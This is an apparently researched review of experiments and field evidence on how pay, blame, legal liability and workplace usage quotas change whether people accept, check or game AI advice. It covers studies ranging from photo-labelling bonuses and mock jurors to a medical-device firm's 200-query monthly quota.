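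| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The percentages are averages weighted toward people who behaved consistently. Someone who never accepts the AI's answer is perfectly consistent, which is probably why the overall 13.0% is lower than both flat-bonus figures beneath it.

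Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted, but only the targeted bonus raised accuracy where people do better than the AI. The flat bonus also paid people to "solve" problems on which they already agreed with the AI. They could enter the answer they had seen on the previous screen and earn 6p instead of 3p, and some later said they had done this. People chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time under the flat bonus, 31.8% under the targeted bonus and 17.3% at baseline. These figures overstate the gaming because they include people who worked out the same answer honestly. There was no bonus to collect at baseline, and honest matches would rise anyway as more people chose to solve.

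Copying also complicates the reliance figures, because the acceptance rate doesn't count people who chose to solve and then used the AI's answer. Many people probably did this on the photographs where the AI does better. The targeted bonus cut acceptance on those photographs from 73.4% to 52.3%, which Holstein and colleagues count as a drawback because people refused good advice. But if people had discarded good advice, their accuracy should have gone down, and it went up.

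The targeted bonus had a clearer effect on workload. Participants reported a higher mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number finished gives roughly 16.3 right answers per person at baseline, 17.0 under the flat bonus and 15.4 under the targeted one. The targeted-bonus group was therefore the most accurate but gave the fewest right answers in five minutes. That may suit an employer who loses a lot on each mistake, but not one who cares more about volume.

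The accuracy results are also less certain than reported. Holstein and colleagues describe them as statistically significant, but their test statistics imply thousands of independent observations in each group, and each group had only 60 people. By the ordinary formula for comparing two groups of that size, the overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations from the targeted bonus could easily be chance, and so could the gain of about seven points (0.25 standard deviations) where people do better. The fall in acceptance was well over one standard deviation under either bonus, which would be significant by any reasonable test. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that pay changes whether people accept an AI's answer, but only suggests that a targeted bonus improves the final decision.

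### An early test with losses

Haduong and Smith noted in 2024 that research on AI advice had mostly left out personal stakes. For their experiments, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some workers had a fixed payment. Others had a bonus that shrank with each mistake, a design based on people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Each mistake took 80 cents from a possible $2 on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents from a possible $1 on low-stakes reviews.

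On high-stakes reviews, workers switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. On low-stakes reviews, they were worse at resisting it. Overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 48% under fixed pay, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. These results don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making.

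The workers had little chance of doing better because they couldn't tell genuine reviews from fake ones, nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. Pay made people change their minds more often, 16.3% of the time instead of 11.6%, but didn't help them judge when to do so. The differences were also tiny and came from only 85 people. In a second experiment with 76 other people, the AI highlighted words to explain its advice. The improvement in taking good advice was no longer significant, and workers on performance pay were worse at resisting bad advice on low-stakes reviews.

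### Better AI and less effort

The best-known field experiment in this area, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the quality of the AI and kept the pay scheme the same. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen applications for a software engineering job. Each screened 12 for practice, with feedback, and then 32 that counted. They had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone, which he could compare with the candidates' scores in an international skills survey. One group worked without AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the recruiters knew which kind they had. All of them earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

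| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. This fits the prediction that people make less effort as AI gets better. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it's at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. The two AI groups didn't differ significantly in how many times they clicked to open parts of an application.

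Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference was larger, and on the edge of statistical significance, on a ten-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that recruiters using the 85% accurate AI got only about 74% of the decisions right, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

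His objection is persuasive for this task. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person who makes the effort always reaches the right decision, so less effort always reduces accuracy, but the recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work less when they have a better AI, but weak evidence that an employer should choose a worse one. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. His experiment can't test this, because everyone had the same bonus.

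### Whether pay moves people towards the better source

Pay for accuracy may move people towards whichever source is more accurate, which would explain the results for both the Vienna apartments and the film questions. Pay increased reliance on the algorithm, which was better than people at pricing apartments, and reduced reliance on the AI, which was worse than people at the film questions. Holstein and colleagues' bonuses don't test this explanation, because they rewarded people for choosing to solve the problem, which discouraged them from accepting any advice, good or bad.

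But the movement was small in both cases, and people can only move towards the better source if they can tell which one it is. In the hotel experiment they had almost no way to tell, and pay didn't improve their accuracy. In the film experiments, people who remembered the scene had a reason to reject the advice, but those who had never seen the film had only a fluent answer to judge by. Holstein and colleagues' baseline group, who saw the AI's confidence on the screen, accepted its answer 73% of the time where the AI did better and 22% of the time where people did better, so they were already choosing fairly well without any bonus for independent work.

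Knowing how accurate an AI is doesn't ensure that people rely on it appropriately. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their AI's accuracy and could earn more by being accurate, but they still overrode it when it was better than they were. They may not have realised that their own accuracy was only about 72%. Experienced recruiters gained less from perfect predictions than inexperienced ones (about 11 percentage points compared with 17), which would make sense if the experienced ones overestimated their own judgement.

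Another possibility is that pay makes people act more firmly on what they already believe. In the Vienna experiment, performance pay had its largest effect on the first apartment, before people had any experience of the algorithm's advice. They may have assumed that an algorithm would be good at prices and happened to be right. The film experiments count somewhat against this, because participants were very confident in the answers they gave with AI, yet pay still made them use it less.

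To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to use a single task and vary the pay, the AI's accuracy and whether people could see a reliable sign of when it was wrong. None of the experiments described here varied all three. If pay improves judgement, people should accept wrong advice less often and reject correct advice less often. If it only changes how willing they are to defer, one of these mistakes should become rarer and the other more common, as happened to Ben.

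Most participants also had much less at stake than they would at work: pennies for a photograph or 10 cents for a film question, with no job or reputation to lose. Most were online volunteers doing short tasks, and Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions for failed attention checks, distraction or the use of AI in written answers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals doing familiar work, but only for about an hour. These effects may run in the same direction in a workplace, but they are unlikely to be the same size.

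The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than in the cases where the theory predicts the most trouble. Except when its predictions were perfect, the recruiters' AI was wrong at least 15% of the time, and the hotel and film advice was wrong much more often. At those rates, a person who checks will soon find a mistake. These experiments can't show whether a bonus would keep someone checking for months when only one answer in a thousand is wrong.

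## Finding out who is blamed when the AI is wrong

Few people earn a bonus at work for each right answer. Much of the harm they suffer from a mistake comes from being blamed for it, such as through a reprimand, a lost lawsuit or a lost election. When the amount of blame depends on what the AI advised, people have a reason to follow or override the AI that is unrelated to which answer is more likely to be right.

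### The blame table

An assessor can look for this by comparing four cases: a person followed the AI or overrode it, and turned out right or wrong. Suppose the insurance reviewer from the earlier example expects these consequences, expressed in money:

| | She turns out right | She turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the AI | £0 | loses £20 |
| She overrode the AI | £0 | loses £100 |

If an employee follows a bad recommendation from the software, her manager mostly blames it, but if she overrides a good one, he asks why she thought she knew better.

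Now suppose she has read a file and disagrees with the AI. She can only pay or refuse, so one of them must be right, and she correctly puts her own chance at 70%. If she overrides the AI, she has a 30% chance of losing £100, an expected loss of £30. If she follows it, she has a 70% chance of losing £20, an expected loss of £14. She doesn't overtrust the AI, but following it is safer for her even though it is the worse decision. Over 100 such files, she would make 70 mistakes by following the AI instead of 30 by overriding it. If each mistake costs the insurer or a claimant £200, her caution saves her £1,600 and costs them £8,000.

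With these entries, overriding is safer for her only if her chance of being right is greater than:

blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrongly following)

In the example, the threshold is 100/120, or 83%. If she expected the same blame for both mistakes, it would be 50%. Giving her £50 of credit for each correct override would also lower it, to 100/170, or 59%. But a manager can only give credit for overrides he hears about, and a correct decision rarely gives anyone a reason to reopen the file.

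The entries should also allow for the chance that someone notices a mistake. Suppose the insurer deducts £100 for every mistake it finds, whatever the AI advised, but a supervisor rereads half of the overrides and only a tenth of the accepted recommendations. The expected loss is then £50 for a mistaken override and £10 for a mistaken acceptance, so the difference in inspection rates is enough to put the threshold at 83% again.

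To fill in the table, the assessor can describe the same mistake, with the same harm, to several reviewers and ask what would happen to them if they had made it by following the AI, and what would happen if they had made it by overriding the AI. Records of past warnings and audits show what happened in real cases. If reviewers expect more blame for overriding the AI than the records justify, telling them so may be enough.

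*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a similar problem, in which an error is worse for the decision-maker if she departed from the recommendation, perhaps because departures trigger audits. People then respond too strongly to the algorithm. One of the paper's proposals is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. But in an office where relying on AI looks lazy, people may reject good advice. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment mentioned earlier, workers took less of the AI's advice and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

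### Making people answer for accuracy

If people expect more blame for every wrong decision, they should check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a flight simulation with an automated aid. They counted omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where people follow the aid's wrong instruction despite better information that contradicts it. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

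Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how common these errors were in a similar simulation without that pressure. Eighty students, participating for course credit, had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced 94 of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while the others missed 0.2 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate.

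On average, these students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. So they overrelied on it without overtrusting it, understandably, since they faced no penalty for mistakes. They also responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the students without an aid (89 compared with 84), so removing the aid would have been a poor remedy.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. This may be because pilots already answer for their flying at work, so the experiment added little accountability. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only by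 going back through the data, and it may exist because careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

### What mock jurors think of doctors

For doctors, part of the blame table depends on what a jury would decide. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

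*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts rather than juries.

| Average rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
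|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Overrode it and gave the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Overrode it and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, but its statistical comparisons imply a figure of about 6.1.)

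All four groups rated a doctor who overrode standard advice as less reasonable than one who followed it. But those two doctors also gave different doses, and the high dose would have looked reckless to some people anyway. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. In the first study, a doctor with the AI's support was rated 1.22 points more reasonable than one who had gone against it, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points. Among Americans in 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29.

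The smaller numbers may mean that Americans have become less impressed by medical AI, but Tacconelli and colleagues also reworded the question, so the studies don't reliably measure a trend.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, liability gave doctors much less reason to agree with it. The original US participants rated following it about half a point higher than overriding it, and in the later samples the difference was not statistically significant. So a doctor who wants to avoid blame has the strongest reason to follow the AI when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway.

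These ratings cover only decisions that ended in harm. A doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's standard advice has a 20% chance of harming her patient and her own plan has a 5% chance. If a harmed patient would win 30% of cases where the doctor followed the AI and 60% where she overrode it, her risk of losing a case is 6% if she follows the AI and 3% if she overrides it. Doctors who are confident that the AI is wrong can therefore be legally safer overriding it, even if jurors judge overriding more harshly.

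### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Radiology gives jurors a simpler case, because the AI either flagged the abnormality or didn't. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five versions, one without AI and four with it. These are the results for the brain bleed:

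| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about a third |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Contradicting an AI that was right raised the radiologist's chance of losing by about a third. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, and Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

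Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a scan, but the radiologist sees nothing. If she orders another test and it finds no bleed, the patient worries for a day and somebody pays for the test, but the radiologist is unlikely to be sued. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, she will probably lose in court. Radiologists had more legal reason to fear a miss than a false alarm long before AI, and the flag increases that difference.

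In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same team looked for a way to reduce the penalty. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors therefore gave credit for visible independent work as well as for agreeing with the AI. However, the second reading takes time, and the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

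Mock jurors also don't hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, so these percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts. They are better evidence of the direction in which fear of being sued is likely to influence a doctor's decisions.

### Recommendations that give judges cover

In some jobs the blame comes from voters. A US judge who sets bail decides whether someone who has been arrested must put up money to leave jail before trial. Voters can see the judge's mistake when a defendant released without bail money commits a crime, but if the judge keeps a harmless defendant in jail, nobody can know that he would have behaved well.

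*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models this imbalance. Suppose half of defendants stay in jail when a judge demands money, and she loses 10 units of reputation for each detention and 100 for each release that goes wrong. Demanding money then loses her 5 units on average, so she does it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If an official recommendation to release halves her blame for a bad release, she loses only 50 units for it, and her threshold rises to 10%. She now releases defendants with risks between 5% and 10% without demanding money, although her opinion of them hasn't changed.

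A new law in Kentucky provided a natural experiment. Judges there could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. They made up 90% of defendants, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants that way. The scores were still calculated the same way. If recommendations affect judges only by telling them about risk, the law should have had little effect on their decisions.

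Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and found that such releases rose by roughly 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group. Part of this rise may have come from the risk scores, because the law also required judges to consider them and some hadn't done so before. She estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30–40% increase in releases among borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Among defendants facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score, the chance of release without money rose by about 15 percentage points.

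The evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is strong. Albright infers that blame was the reason, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Judges knew from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied out of respect for it. They also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright is suitably cautious in her summary for the Minneapolis Fed, where she calls the results consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

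More accountability can push judges in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. This effect faded shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial changed little. The students in the flight simulation were accountable for every kind of mistake, but voters mostly see the cases where a judge releases someone who then commits misconduct.

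### Tennis umpires who feared one mistake more

An electronic review system for tennis shows how people may respond when one mistake becomes more awkward than another. From 2006, professional players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Umpires made their calls without seeing the Hawk-Eye result, so they couldn't follow it and could only try to avoid being corrected in public.

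When an umpire wrongly called a ball in, the correction usually settled the point, but a wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it. That decision could start another argument.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches without review with 589 matches that had it. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, umpires wrongly called about 25% in before review was introduced, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterward. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls, the mistake that led to arguments, fell by 4.1 points.

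They didn't become careless. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, though that difference could be due to chance. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the change.

Players also got 34% of the wrong "in" calls overturned, compared with 22% of the wrong "out" calls. Umpires thus moved towards the mistake that review was more likely to expose, which suggests that they cared more about the trouble a correction caused than about how often they were corrected. Within matches, they also became more likely to call close balls in after a public correction of an "out" call.

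The tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and most matches without it came earlier. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that calls shifted is still fairly convincing, but they can't tell whether the cause was embarrassment, learning or a dislike of arguments.

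### Taking the blame and passing it on

The person closest to the machine can also be blamed for something she could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owners. The claims reviewer would be in this position if her insurer paid her for two minutes a file, told the public that a human reviews every claim, and dismissed her when a bad decision reached the newspapers.

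Heavy blame does little good in such a job. If she has no access to the documents, checking will almost never catch the error, so even the threat of dismissal won't make it worthwhile to check. She may instead ask for higher pay, leave, or override the AI whenever that looks safer.

In the opposite case, a decision-maker uses the machine to avoid blame. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating a decision also protects people from punishment by others. One player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player, and those who lost out could pay to punish either of them. When the second player chose the unfair split, they mostly punished that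 player rather than the one who had delegated. The delegate in this experiment was a person. A machine has no money to lose, so people might instead punish whoever delegated to it, or punish no one.

The two cases can happen together. A manager who chose the AI can say that a trained reviewer approved each decision, while the reviewer takes the blame for a system she didn't choose. An assessor therefore needs separate blame tables for the manager and the reviewer.

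### Making the user pay

Courts can change the incentives of people who use AI by making them liable for the harm it causes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models when this is a good idea. In the model, an AI advises a user on whether to do something profitable that may harm other people, such as building to a design that may be flawed. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, giving a plausible answer based on false information, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. Otherwise it is right, so an AI that hallucinates 20% of the time is right 90% of the time. The user can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations but not all.

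A user who is liable for all the harm checks whenever the expected benefit to everyone justifies the cost. If someone else is liable, he has less reason to check, though he still has his reputation to protect. But making the user liable gives the developer no reason to improve the AI, so De Chiara and colleagues conclude that it is worth doing only if it leads the user to check. As in the earlier models, a better AI can make things worse by discouraging worthwhile checks.

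Lawyers are a good test because they are already responsible for what they file. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to check. Yet lawyers keep citing invented cases. In the best-known example, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz relied on ChatGPT for the brief with six made-up citations mentioned earlier. In 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty on him, a colleague and their firm.

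Even a lawyer who understands the risk may not check his citations if the penalty is small. Suppose checking a brief takes £50 of his time, and one AI draft in fifty contains an invented case. He then spends £2,500 of time for each invented case he catches. If half of the filings with invented cases lead to a £5,000 penalty, checking is only just worthwhile, leaving aside his reputation and his duty to the client.

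Judges have begun to impose harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there wouldn't be so many earlier cases to cite. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which grew from a few cases in 2023 to several hundred by late 2025.

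The judge may be right that fines are too small, but the number of cases can't establish it. A hypothetical example shows why:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts containing an invented case | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share that lawyers file without checking | 20% | 10% |
| Filings with an invented case | 100 | 500 |
| Share that the court or the other side notices | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 30 | 300 |

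The count rises tenfold even though lawyers have become twice as careful, because more of them use AI and judges who have read about earlier cases are better at spotting new ones. Many recorded cases also involve people representing themselves, who aren't subject to professional discipline. Nor can sanctions deter people who overtrust the AI, because they see no risk to avoid. Schwartz, for example, told the court he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases.

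A better test would be to take random samples of filings from a court before and after it imposed a well-publicised sanction, look up every citation, and compare the results with those from courts where nothing had changed. Researchers would also need to estimate how many of the filings used AI. If the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases fell faster in the court that imposed the sanction, deterrence would be a reasonable explanation, even if the total number of such filings was still rising.

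## Judging workplace targets for AI use and output

An employer's target can affect everyone on a team every month, while courts punish only a few of the people who hand in unchecked AI output. Some employers now require staff to use AI a certain amount, and others expect more output because staff have AI. Workers may respond to these targets in quite different ways, though news reports often treat the results as one problem.

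| What the worker does | Effect on the employer's records | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the AI pointless requests to meet a quota | AI use looks higher than it is | The content of the requests, compared between people with different quotas |
| Accepts AI output unchecked to meet an output target | Output rises, and the records may look healthy | A fresh check of randomly chosen work, done with and without the target |
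| Hides her use of AI | AI use looks lower than it is | Private answers, or traces in the work, compared with what she tells her manager |

Accepting AI output without checking it can be overreliance, but sending pointless requests or hiding AI use is not in itself overreliance. Someone who sends pointless requests doesn't rely on the answers, and someone who hides her use of AI may still check every word. Sending pointless requests is gaming, which means raising a measured number without doing what it was meant to measure. Some participants in Holstein and colleagues' study also gamed a measure, on a small scale, when they copied the AI's answer to collect a bonus for independent work.

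### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on staff gaming targets at work. It studies a large medical-device company with branches across China. On 1 March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had tried it. The chief executive's office then told everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who fell short once would get a warning, and those who did so repeatedly would be fined RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay.

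In April, 31.2% of the staff used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. The quota probably caused this sudden rise, but it started everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group. About 41% of staff had still never submitted a query by the end of June.

Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query, which allowed them to look for gaming in three ways.

They first counted queries and found that 12% of the monthly records of people who used the assistant at all showed exactly 200. If the counts had been spread evenly between 1 and 220, fewer than one record in 200 would have shown that number. They also found that 95% of records were at or below 220. This is weaker evidence, because those records include people who stopped far short of the quota as well as people who only just met it.

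They then classed a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same person had sent that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or unrelated to work. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were low quality. The classifier agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000 queries, but neither could detect whether the person needed the answer. If a salesman invented a sensible question about a catheter to fill his quota, it would not count as low quality. Some people also repeat a question because they hope for a better answer, and those repeats would count as low quality. The true share of empty queries could therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

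The timing of the queries also suggested gaming. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7–8% for each of the last few workdays.

### What disappeared when the quota fell

After three months, branches reported that staff found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters reduced it to 100 in July without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota through December.

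Because of the delay, Gong and colleagues could compare staff in branches that had switched with staff in branches that hadn't, month by month. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected the whole company.

| Effect of switching to the lower quota | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All queries, per person per month | 28.7 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
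| Other queries | 2.7 fewer (could be chance) |
| Monthly sales, sales staff only | 7% higher |

About 90% of the queries lost after the quota cut were low quality. Many people still did just enough to meet the quota, with 11% of active monthly records now showing exactly 100 queries. But 25% of records exceeded 110, compared with 5% that had exceeded 220 under the old quota. Even people who had tried the assistant voluntarily in March sent fewer low-quality queries after the cut, so the original quota had probably led interested users to pad their numbers too.

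The result for useful queries is less precise than it looks, as the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about six. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew and came close to statistical significance. The average also combines two groups that changed in opposite directions. People who used to finish near 200 cut their useful queries along with the useless ones, while others sent more useful ones.

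All these estimates assume that, if the quota had stayed at 200, AI use and sales in the branches that switched would have followed the same trend as in the branches that hadn't. In support of this, Gong and colleagues report that the branches looked similar beforehand, that their earlier characteristics didn't predict when they switched, and that the two groups showed no sign of diverging before the change. Many staff in the branches that kept the old quota also continued to stop near 200, so news of the change doesn't seem to have affected their behaviour.

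The branches were not assigned at random. Those whose managers act quickly on a memo may differ in other ways, and a statistical test on only 42 branches can easily miss such differences. Most of the branches that switched did so after three months under the quota, which left little time for diverging trends to show up. If a local manager relaxed other burdens in the same month, the effect of that change would be mistaken for an effect of the quota.

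This matters most for sales, which the researchers could observe for just over 500 people in eight branches. The 7% rise held when they dropped any one branch and when they used a statistical method suited to so few branches. It is still surprisingly large. In a working month of 160 hours, 7% is about 11 hours, so if saved time were the whole explanation, each of the 29 missing queries would have taken 23 minutes. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant better or avoided an end-of-month rush that interfered with selling, but they can't separate these explanations. The study gives strong evidence that a high quota produced empty queries and promising evidence that it reduced sales, though the sales result needs repeating in another company.

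An employer also can't use the study to decide what quota to set. Nobody knows whether a quota of 100 queries from the start would have led as many people to try the assistant, or whether a single compulsory training session would have worked as well.

### Rankings, promotions and a shared bonus

In 2026, journalists described similar incentives at better-known companies. Several involved tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sellers often charge by the token. Staff call using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

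The Amazon entries below come from The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* and a July article in The Irish Times, both of which draw on Financial Times reporting. Digital Trends summarised a September WIRED report about Meta.

| | What the company did or said | What unnamed employees said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by token use. Said the figures didn't count in performance reviews. | Some people ran unnecessary tasks to raise their token use. Managers did look at the figures. |
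| Meta | Told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would count in reviews. A spokesperson said that the company had always judged people on their contributions. | Some people prompted AI tools more often just to raise their numbers. |

Amazon took its rankings offline after the Financial Times wrote about them in May, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Meta's ranking, which an employee had created and which awarded titles such as "Token Legend", came down after details became public. In September, Meta told engineers that it wouldn't use token counts to measure their impact.

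Amazon's statement about reviews and the employee's account may both be accurate. A manager who sees a number every week can be influenced by it even if it isn't part of the official review. Staff respond to what they expect the manager to do, just as the claims reviewer responded to the blame she expected.

These reports establish that some people gamed the rankings, but not how many. The withdrawal of a ranking doesn't prove that gaming was widespread either, because the company may want to avoid bad publicity or reduce its bill. The Irish Times article links the change of mood partly to the rising cost of tokens.

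By February, the consultancy Accenture had tied senior staff's promotion prospects to their use of its AI tools, according to the same article. A promotion is worth far more than avoiding a fine of RMB 200, so senior employees there might have more reason to inflate their usage, though no public evidence shows whether any did.

The law firm Shoosmiths offered to add £1 million to a shared bonus pool if staff sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a year, although Mondaq notes that the payment also depended on the firm's financial results. The 1,200 staff reached the target four months early, averaging about 100 prompts per person per month. Each prompt earned the pool £1 on average, but its sender could expect less than a tenth of a penny of that. A lawyer acting alone therefore had almost no financial reason to invent prompts, though colleagues or managers could still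 have urged her to.

Even pointless prompts might have served the target's purpose. Shoosmiths' chief executive, David Jackson, said that the firm just wanted people to use the technology and was "less concerned about what they did with it". If the aim is to get people to open a program for the first time, a silly question partly achieves it. But that is true only of the first few prompts, and the firm has since tied its bonus to a target for training accreditations instead.

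An employer can also count how often staff disagree with AI. Andrew Chin of the investment manager AllianceBernstein says his firm asks its asset managers how many times they challenged or overrode the AI, and how often they were right. Counting only the overrides would encourage people to reject good advice. The second question removes much of that incentive, provided that someone other than the asset manager judges whether they were right.

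### Looking for gaming in a usage log

The medical-device study suggests what an employer should look for. Each sign can also have an innocent cause, so it needs a second check.

| Sign in the log | Possible innocent cause | Second check |
|---|---|---|
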